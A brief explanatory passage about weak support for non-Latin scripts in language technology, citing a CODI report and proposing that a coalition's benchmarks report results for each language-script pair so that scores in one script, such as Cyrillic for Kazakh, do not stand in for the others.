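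Neither the Gates coalition's statement nor CODI's announcement mentions scripts. CODI's separate October report, *Global Web* (2026), lists weak support for non-Latin scripts among the technical obstacles and notes that text in a script may be readable on screen but impossible to search. The report draws on a survey of 17 organisations that work with underserved language communities. The obstacle they named most often was short-term funding for single projects, which suits a one-off dataset better than a keyboard or font that needs years of maintenance.

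The coalition's planned benchmarks could hide poor performance in a language's other scripts if they list each language only once, because a good score in Cyrillic would then count for all of Kazakh or Mongolian. Reporting separate results for each language-script pair would prevent this. For Kazakh at least, a program could convert the same test questions from one script to the other.
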